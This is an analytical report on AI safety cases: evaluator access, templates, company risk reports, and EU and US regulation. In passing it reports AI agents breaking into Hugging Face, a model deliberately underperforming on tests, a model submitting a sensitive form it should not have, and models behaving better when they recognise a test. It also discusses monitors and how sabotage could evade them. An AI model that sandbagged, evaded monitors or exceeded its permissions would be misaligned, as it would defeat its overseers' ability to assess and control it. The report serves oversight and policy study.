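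| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | At first, selected models, training checkpoints and data, monitoring records and researchers | A few models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |
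| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it has not pre-approved | OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | No veto on findings; narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

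Even METR's terms at Anthropic do not include access to a model's architecture. Without it, an evaluator may not know that the model uses looped Transformers, the technique in GPT-6 Astra that worried some experts.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise, though he is glad it exists. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

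The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype, so if Transluce found a similar problem in a similar model, it could not tell the public. Transluce would give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them, but that committee is part of OpenAI's organisation.

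Apollo's terms also restrict what it can publish from conversations. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency". They let Apollo warn readers that evidence is missing, which is valuable but doesn't replace the evidence.

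Some of the planned work is nevertheless more thorough than a review of a finished document. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and to set its own priorities within agreed limits. METR's earlier investigation of the Hugging Face break-in did not cover training.

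Both companies choose their evaluators, and some evaluators have other reasons to stay on good terms with them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture for its work and that the two already run a joint business group. Several evaluators have signed an open letter against significant commercial ties of this kind. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI is covering the computing costs.

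Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, questions whether even good evaluators should be asked for verdicts yet. She worked on the Hugging Face investigation and thinks companies' claims about loss of control are mostly too vague to verify. She wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers need to trust only their honesty and not their judgement. Competitors could then copy methods that work, outside scientists could join the debate, and everyone could see which evaluators were good.

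METR's report on Anthropic supports Cotra's concern. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an equally honest evaluator might have reached a different conclusion. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff make complete openness impossible. Her team published its methods for the Hugging Face investigation but not its prompts or code.

### Openness and candour

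Publication can also make a safety case less honest. Engineers who expect competitors, journalists and lawyers to read their list of weaknesses may write a shorter one. They have reason to worry about legal action. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company lawyer might conclude from this that staff should record fewer incidents.

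Suppose a developer knows of 20 weaknesses and might record 18 in a confidential safety case but only 12 in a public one. If it published the case, the public would learn of 12 weaknesses instead of none, but reviewers would learn of six fewer. The developer can avoid some of this loss by keeping a full list for reviewers and publishing a shorter version that states how many entries it leaves out.

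The Yucca Mountain database shows that people are sometimes most candid when they expect no outside readers. In 2005, a Department of Energy contractor reviewing old emails for the database, called the Licensing Support Network, found messages in which a government scientist wrote that he had made up records of his work. The work concerned how water seeps into the mountain, and the Department had the modelling redone. Without the duty to deposit documents, the emails might have gone unnoticed. But anyone who learned of the episode also had a reason to put less in writing.

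Airlines learned that keeping warnings private can be deadly. In 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early on its way to Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The US aviation regulator set up a national reporting scheme the next year. It soon handed the scheme to NASA, because pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

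AI companies have no comparable protection for staff. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account, and the public evidence does not show who is right. Even a mistaken fear of dismissal would make embedded evaluators less effective, because they depend on staff to tell them what is missing from the documents. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

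Anonymity would protect AI companies less well than it protects pilots. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so readers could often guess which one had filed a report about a particular kind of model. Governments could instead limit the penalties for weaknesses that a company records and reports promptly, and keep the full penalties for those it conceals. They would have to draw the limits carefully, or a company could escape responsibility for a reckless decision by reporting it.

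## How do published AI safety cases measure up?

Researchers have published templates for AI safety cases, Anthropic has published reports arguing that its models pose little risk, and OpenAI has published guidelines for cases that it keeps mostly private. None of these is a full safety case as the nuclear industry uses the term, but they contain enough to judge by the four criteria.

### The cyber inability template

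*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model isn't capable enough to create serious cyber risks. As a template, it describes the evidence a developer would need but contains no results from a real model.

The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it. Goemans and colleagues chose not to put a number on "unacceptable". Nobody can yet calculate the probability of a catastrophe from test scores, and they thought a number would suggest more rigour than the methods have. The argument then becomes more specific in five steps:

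1. Cyberattacks are either conventional, meaning that they resemble known attacks, or novel. The model must pose no unacceptable risk of either kind.
2. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models. Each one names an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who looks for software flaws in a country's critical infrastructure.
3. The model "cannot uplift" that person, meaning that a non-expert who uses it still performs worse than a cybersecurity apprentice.
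4. The developer tests this with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text in a practice system. The scores must stay below the level set for an apprentice.
5. The testers brought out the most the model can do, and the model did not deliberately underperform.

Suppose non-experts with a search engine solve 10 of 50 exercises and apprentices solve 25. If non-experts using the model solve 18, the developer would report no uplift because they still score below the apprentices. That conclusion assumes that the exercises predict success against a real power grid, and that the volunteers try as hard as criminals would. If more determined non-experts would have solved 26, the claim is false. These assumptions are the weakest part of the template. Goemans and colleagues recognise the problem, and say that an inability case loses credibility without reliable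 data on how much models help people.

The definition of uplift also covers attackers' skill but not the number of attacks. A model that helped thousands of non-experts launch simple attacks would pass if none of them reached an apprentice's skill level. Goemans and colleagues leave this for further research.

To support completeness, the template requires developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, because an AI model that cannot help with simple attacks probably cannot help with harder ones. This assumes that the same tasks are difficult for AI models and people, but a model might be bad at deceiving a victim on the telephone and still search a million lines of code for flaws faster than any expert. Developers have only expert judgement to show which attacks are easiest for a model.

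Goemans and colleagues label three claims about coverage as assumptions and give no evidence for them. One is true by definition, since every attack is either conventional or novel. The other two, which could be false, are that the developer has considered every relevant aspect of the test tasks and that it knows every important reason why a test might underestimate the model. They also attach defeaters to particular steps, such as the risk that testers under commercial pressure choose tasks the model does badly. Their template is far from complete, but it is easy to trace because a reviewer can find these gaps in minutes.

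Parts of the 2024 safety case template by Goemans and colleagues are out of date. They thought that the models of the day were very unlikely to be capable of deliberate underperformance, but OpenAI's o3 later underperformed deliberately in tests. Now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, the developer of a comparable model could hardly argue that the model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. The developer would have to argue from its safeguards instead, which requires different evidence.

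### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has gone further than a template by making arguments about its own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They wrote it as practice for duties Anthropic might later adopt under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

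METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's top claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did not pose a "significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". The wording makes the source of a disagreement hard to identify, because two people could agree on every fact and still differ over what counts as significant. METR saw the unredacted draft and agreed with Anthropic's overall assessment.

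Anthropic also applied the conclusion to future models, as long as they fell within a stated scope. This is sensible when releases are frequent, since a company can't write a new case from scratch every few weeks. But much depends on whoever decides whether a new model falls within that scope.

Later reviews clearly recorded which version they assessed. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and explained how its two reviews differed. In its review of the March version, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but thought additional analysis would improve the report in places.

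In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR published an original and an updated review of that section, and advised readers to use the original, which covers the report as METR first received it. Readers can compare the two reviews to see how far METR's opinion depended on later changes.

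### The August 2026 report

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, looks much more like a safety case. It has eight numbered claims, some with numbered claims beneath them. Six of the eight combine the three usual types of argument:

- **Inability:** the models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", so they would have trouble doing serious harm unnoticed.
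- **Trustworthiness:** Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, or from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It considers severe hidden misalignment of a pervasive kind, which would not be confined to certain contexts, "very unlikely".
- **Safeguards:** if a model is misaligned anyway, Anthropic's protections have a reasonable chance of preventing a catastrophe.

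The other two claims are that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low and that "threat modeling is sufficient". The claim about threat modelling is an improvement on a framework that only lists risks, because Anthropic has to defend its list. The section also covers both the company's and its customers' use of its models, and the report discusses unreleased models, which matter, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

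Anthropic's argument depends most on its claim about severe, pervasive, hidden misalignment. It supports this claim with its experience with earlier models and adversarially designed training, a review of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. It describes what this evidence shows as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

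Combining evidence like this is reasonable if the pieces would fail for different reasons. But the record of earlier models and the assessment of current ones probably both rely partly on good behaviour in tests, so both could be misleading if models behave better when they recognise a test.

Anthropic's safeguards offer the least reassurance for the same kind of misalignment. Anthropic considers a resulting catastrophe only "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and spends less than a page on this claim after about ten pages on milder cases. If "very unlikely" meant 1% and "somewhat likely" meant 60%, the chance of a catastrophe by this route would be at most 0.4%, four times the limit that Clymer and colleagues used as an illustration. These percentages are invented, and different ones could put the risk well below the limit. Goemans and colleagues had good reason to avoid false precision,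 but readers need at least a rough numerical range for such terms to compare the conclusion with any standard.

Anthropic lists four limitations of its analysis, including that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". An ONR inspector would approve of this disclosure. But the limitation is also a defeater for the claim about hidden misalignment, so Anthropic needs to answer it as well as disclose it.

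The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the risk assessment. A model may well find errors that people miss, and Anthropic discloses that it used one, as ONR now expects nuclear operators to do. But the review should not count as an independent check, because a misaligned model might have reason to approve a case for its own safety.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's outside opinion. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions.

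According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questions the risk report's methodology but affirms that risk is low. These views are compatible, since a reviewer can doubt an argument and believe its conclusion for other reasons. A licensing regulator, however, needs the operator's own argument to justify the conclusion, partly because the operator will use that argument to decide what it may safely change.

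Anthropic published new evidence within weeks. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended behaviour. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the incidents involved US government websites. Anthropic judged that they had minimal real-world impact.

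The incidents support the August claim about known misalignment in one respect, because little harm followed. They may also weaken it, because the list Anthropic assessed left out any behaviour it did not know about in August. With a register of claims, Anthropic could record both effects and mark the claim for review before the next report.

### Results without an argument

Anthropic publishes a system card with every model release but a risk report only every three to six months. A developer can report many results in a system card without explaining why they show that the model is safe enough for a particular use.

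OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, disclosed that the model had become harder to monitor, but a reader cannot tell from this alone whether Astra is still safe to use. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards work only if monitors catch at least 90% of sabotage attempts. The safeguards would still work after a fall from 99% to 93%, but not after an equal fall from 92% to 86%. A safety case would have to state the required detection rate and which claims depend on it.

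System cards are still important evidence, and they come out when the model is released. A model released the day after a risk report could be in use for up to six months before the next report. Until then, the developer would have to show that an earlier argument covers the new model, as Anthropic tried to do by extending the scope of its pilot report to future models.

### OpenAI's guidelines and private cases

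In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI described what the documentation for a training run should contain. The technical part covers how the company trains the model to behave as intended, contains it during training, and monitors it. The guidelines include no claims about a particular model and no test results.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu Shuqing, 2026) describes how OpenAI reviews safety cases for its training runs. Once a case is finished, a different member of staff must look for holes in the argument and write a dissent report with an independent assessment of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must immediately activate a plan to pause all the affected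 runs.

The dissent report addresses Nancy Leveson's complaint about confirmation bias well, because it makes someone responsible for looking for danger. The rule on pausing also sets a condition under which the case expires. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case could not find such a condition in it. But the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI, so they may all feel the same pressure to finish a valuable training run.

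The Indian Express reported that OpenAI also recommended storing its agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them afterwards. This would help with traceability, since an investigator could trust that the record had not changed since the run, but it would not show whether the safety case described that record fairly.

In November, OpenAI was vaguer about who checks the safety reviews it now requires at each stage. It wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every research task in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case.

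Requiring a case for every such task makes it much harder to leave out a dangerous test, which OpenAI's earlier process did before the Hugging Face break-in. But it could lead staff to write cases by habit. If teams start hundreds of tasks a week, reviewers may come to approve most cases after a glance, which is close to what Tim Kelly called the prescriptive safety case.

Outsiders can get some idea of OpenAI's arguments from the four claims that Apollo Research will assess. Two are about training and monitoring. The other two, as quoted by Mowshowitz, are that strong tests did not bring out attempts at subversion and that models have not made any during internal use. The four would make a reasonable middle layer for a safety case about covert misbehaviour, although they leave out deliberate misuse by people. The public would still need to see the main claim they support and the evidence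 for them. Without that evidence, outsiders cannot tell which of the four is weakest.

### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues are unimpressed by most of this work. They first criticise the usual justification for AI safety cases, which is that safety cases have been useful in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. They argue that this track record supports AI safety cases only if AI researchers also adopt the methods those industries use.

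Feakins and colleagues mainly find that the work that normally comes before the argument is missing. In established practice, engineers define the system and its setting, identify hazards, estimate the risks, reduce them, and record what remains. The safety case explains and justifies the results of that process. AI researchers who start with a finished model skip most of it. Feakins and colleagues also criticise AISI researchers' proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage of development affect the risks at the others.

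Feakins and colleagues find that AI researchers are inconsistent about what counts as a hazard. Clymer and colleagues, for example, concentrate on catastrophes involving billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. If a developer accidentally trains a model towards the wrong goal, Feakins and colleagues ask whether that goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much damage. Engineers using a conventional hazard log avoid this problem by recording the hazard first and rating its likelihood and severity separately. A fault that looks minor in today's model is then already in the log when a more capable model makes it serious.

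Feakins and colleagues also object that the cyber template has no argument connecting its claim about novel attacks to the evidence for it. The evidence Goemans and colleagues give is monitoring, a procedure for revising the case and a procedure for taking the model offline. The omission is a flaw in the reasoning as well as the notation, because the missing argument would have to show that the developer could detect and stop a new attack before it did unacceptable harm. Goemans and colleagues list the possibility that harm could come too quickly as a defeater, but leave it unanswered.

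Feakins and colleagues are less convincing when they criticize "risk cases". Clymer and colleagues had suggested that reviewers read a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. But a method can be useful for a purpose its inventors did not have in mind. Nevada's contentions against Yucca Mountain played much the same role as a risk case, and OpenAI's dissent reports would too.

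Feakins and colleagues also present their own worked safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". The case covers two hazards beneath that goal: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They divide the controls into development, deployment and post-deployment, and link each goal to evidence.

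The weapons hazard illustrates the record-keeping. A model learns about weapons from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove all the relevant material. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because that is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and training on feedback may also make the model more likely to flatter its users. A named "risk owner" must accept these problems or pay for further measures. Unlike a list of test scores, the record shows what each measure was for and what it left unsolved.

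The worked case is more useful as an example of how to lay out a safety case than of how to support one with evidence. It covers only two of many possible hazards, so it could not establish its top goal even if every part were true. Its evidence comes from published research, including studies of how to filter training data and block harmful answers. A reader can trace each goal to its sources but cannot learn whether the measures worked in a particular system. Feakins and colleagues call the case illustrative and plan to develop it further.

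The recommendations for developers are to keep hazard logs, record the risks that remain, and make safety arguments that cover a system's whole life. They also call for industry standards that set requirements for particular hazards. One model is the safety integrity level, which specifies how much a safety function must reduce a risk. Carmakers use a version of it under the international standard ISO 26262. AI companies already have capability levels that trigger safeguards, but each company sets its own.

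They also recommend ALARP, partly as an answer to existential risk. They note that if a model had even a tiny chance of wiping out humanity, the severity would seem infinite and would overwhelm the rest of the assessment. ALARP doesn't obviously help, because no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite benefit. A developer would first have to put a finite value on the catastrophe, or keep its probability below a fixed limit.

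### Are early cases supposed to be complete?

Many people who write early AI safety cases would accept much of this criticism and reply that they never claimed their work was finished. Goemans and colleagues say their template "does not guarantee safety". They thought an incomplete argument was still worth writing out because developers were already relying on a similar one without stating it. Once the steps are written down, critics can point to the one they doubt. Buhl and colleagues likewise offered their sketch only as an illustration.

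The sketch by Goemans and colleagues worked well as a research template, as they had hoped. Feakins and colleagues could identify the missing argument about novel attacks only because the sketch included a diagram, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues used the same part of that diagram to show how quickly confidence falls.

The defence is weaker once a company relies on the document to decide whether to train or release a model. Unlike a gap in an unused template, a gap in a real case may leave the public exposed to the risk it should have covered. The company should say which gaps it is accepting, who accepted them and why, and be able to show that the gaps are closing. Anthropic has made visible progress in laying out its argument since the 2025 pilot, but it still lists models recognising tests among the limitations.

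Some critics would rather developers abandoned safety cases. Feakins and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Anthropic's reports are something of a compromise, because the company estimates the risk and admits that some remains. Its staff are therefore freer to report bad news than if they had to prove the model safe. But a company can still become as attached to the conclusion that the risk is "very low" as to the conclusion that the model is safe.

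### Ratings

The ratings below measure how well each document meets a licensing reviewer's needs, not its authors' goals. "Good" means a reviewer could rely on the document for that criterion with minor additions, "partial" means important things are missing, and "poor" means most of what the reviewer needs is missing. The ratings for Google DeepMind's scheming case are based on the gaps its outside reviewers found.

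| Document | Completeness | Technical adequacy | Traceability | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber template, 2024 | Partial: one type of risk, with some coverage assumed | Poor: no results, and weak data on how much models help people | Good: labelled steps from claim to required evidence | Good: public, with its doubts listed |
| Anthropic's sabotage reports, 2025 and early 2026 | Partial: one type of risk, with a stated scope | Partial: METR agreed with the 2025 conclusion but wanted more analysis in 2026 | Partial: evidence mostly clear to METR, but redacted for others | Partial: redacted, with outside reviews |
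| Anthropic's August 2026 report, misalignment section | Partial: defends its choice of threats, but only for misalignment | Partial: several kinds of evidence that may share a weakness | Partial: numbered claims, but redactions interrupt the trail | Partial: limitations listed, but a light outside review |
| Google DeepMind's scheming case | Poor: unclear what "the model" includes or when the case expires | Partial: thin support for an important claim | Poor: some evidence labels lead to very little | Good: outsiders could read it and find the gaps |
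| OpenAI's training guidelines and cases | Partial: guidelines covered one training stage, later extended | Not rated: the evidence is private | Partial: protected records, but no public claims to follow | Poor: guidelines public, cases private |
| Worked case by Feakins and colleagues | Poor: two hazards under a claim about all catastrophes | Poor: research on various models, not evidence about one system | Good: each goal linked to its sources | Good: public and easy to follow |

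Some of these ratings rest on easily checked facts, such as the number of hazards in a diagram or whether a company has published its case. The ratings for technical adequacy depend much more on judgement, especially for Anthropic's August report. Much of the evidence for that report's most important claim could be misleading if models often change their behaviour when they recognise a test. A reader who thinks this is common would have to rate the report's technical adequacy "poor", but one who thinks it is rare could reasonably rate it "good".

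## Do any AI laws require a safety case of this quality?

Of the main AI laws and agreements in Europe and the United States, the EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring a safety case, because companies that sign it must justify why a model's risks are acceptable. The American state laws mostly require companies to describe what they do, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. None of these laws and agreements is a licensing regime.

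| Instrument | Who receives the document | Approval before training or release? | Argument or description? | What follows if it is poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | No | Argument, with evidence | The Commission can require changes, restrict or recall the model, and fine the company |
| California, SB 53 | The public; a state office gets summaries about internal use | No | Description | Fines for breaking the act, but not for weak reasoning |
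| New York, RAISE Act | The public and the state | No | Description | As in California, with higher fines for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | No | Description, plus an audit | An adverse audit |
| White House accord | A committee of the company's own board | No | Neither: an audit of controls | No legal penalty |

### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. Companies may choose another, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who led the drafting, states that following the Code is not conclusive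 evidence of compliance.

A company that signs must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The full text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". The company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A company that took both requirements seriously would write something very like a safety case.

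The Code is stricter on completeness than most companies' own frameworks. Signatories must assess the risks from cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and follow a structured process to look for other risks. They must also describe each version of the model in use and explain their uncertainties about how customers will build the model into products.

The Code's standard for technical adequacy is mixed. Companies must use state-of-the-art tests, including open-ended ones that might reveal unexpected behaviour, and add a safety margin in case the tests don't elicit a model's full capabilities or its safeguards fail. But a company may express its final estimate of a risk as a single word, such as "moderate". It must justify its criteria for acceptable risk but can choose them itself, so one company could release a model that another would hold back.

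For traceability, the Code requires companies to report how they ran and scored each test and how they elicited the model's capabilities. They must also attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which is very few. In the invented Heron example, the company excluded 14 successful attempts out of 400. Five samples drawn from all 400 would include at least one of those 14 only about 16% of the time, and samples drawn only from the attempts the company counted would include none. The AI Office can ask for many more samples, and the Code does not require it to give a reason.

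The report is more transparent to the AI Office, which receives it without redactions unless national security law requires them, than to the public, which gets at most a summary, and only where necessary.

Under the Code, the company must deliver the report by the time it puts the model on the market, but it does not have to wait for a response. A licensing system would require it to wait for the regulator's approval. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late. The company must still send an interim report on time, which contains the justification but not necessarily the test results. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees the test results.

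OpenAI, for example, adopts this wording in its Frontier Governance Framework. It promises to document a justification for accepting each model's risks and the conditions under which that justification may fail. The framework does not include the justifications, so readers cannot judge their quality.

### What the Commission can do about a bad report

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September that the Commission could also recall a model in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

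So far, the Commission has mainly requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. Until the Commission decides a case, companies won't know how weak a justification has to be for the Commission to act.

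It is also unclear how much testing the law covers. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the rules would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

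On that reading, the law begins to apply only once containment has failed. OpenAI never intended to release the main prototype in the Hugging Face break-in, so it would not have had to send the AI Office a Model Report on it. The Code does commit signatories to continue *developing* a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but the Commission may struggle to enforce this commitment before something goes wrong.

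### American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, places most of its duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

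The act is strongest on transparency, because the public gets these documents directly. A developer may redact them to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years. Keeping that text helps traceability a little, since an investigator could later recover the redacted parts. The act also covers risks from internal use, which European enforcement may not reach. However, its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out manipulation.

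SB 53 is weakest on technical adequacy. It sets no minimum standard for tests and does not require a developer to argue that its results show the model is safe enough. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or for breaking its own framework. A developer that follows its framework and reports its results honestly therefore complies, even if the framework is poor.

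The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments dropped the ban. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, so even the earlier version would not have been a licensing regime.

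Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. How much these audits add will depend on what auditors have to check, because an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework could approve a bad framework. Lord Cullen's inquiry heard the same complaint about railway auditors.

Of California's two newer laws, SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 creates rules on AI auditors' registration, independence and accountability. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), endorses both in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. As Lehane describes them, neither law requires a developer to write a safety case or obtain approval. But a state that later wanted to require independent reviews would already have a way to decide who may carry them out.

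### The White House accord

In the one-page accord, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promise four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

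That question is much easier to answer than whether the model is safe. Suppose a company designs a monitor to read one in ten of its agents' transcripts. The auditor could confirm that it does without asking whether one in ten is enough. The accord requires no argument that the controls keep risk at an acceptable level, so what it requires does not meet the definition of a safety case, let alone the four criteria for a good one.

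The accord also has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). It doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method either, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai asks who will audit the AI auditors. The question is fair, though her company sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter accreditation.

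In December the companies agreed on deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards for their controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies have settled the standards.

### Bills that would let Washington stop a model

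Several proposals in Congress go further, though none had passed by mid-October 2026. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. It would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, and it includes independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

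Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Registered evaluators would assess developers periodically and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The danger would have to be a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

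A power to stop a model differs from a licence because the government has to make the case against the model. If nobody has tested a model properly, a licensing regulator can refuse to license it for lack of evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, that lack of evidence would help the company, because the department could not show that a catastrophe was imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

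A federal law could also reduce scrutiny overall. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, possibly including Illinois's audit requirement. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier House draft by Obernolte and Trahan proposed overriding them for three years.

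### The case for licensing

Supporters mainly want to shift the burden of proof to developers. Buhl and colleagues would have reviewers presume a system unsafe, and Amodei wants a regime like aviation's, though his company's draft bill puts much more of the burden on the government. OpenAI has moved some way in the same direction. OpenAI's Lehane does not ask for licensing, but he wants mandatory national rules, including independent assessment, and thinks developers should have to "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place" against misaligned behaviour.

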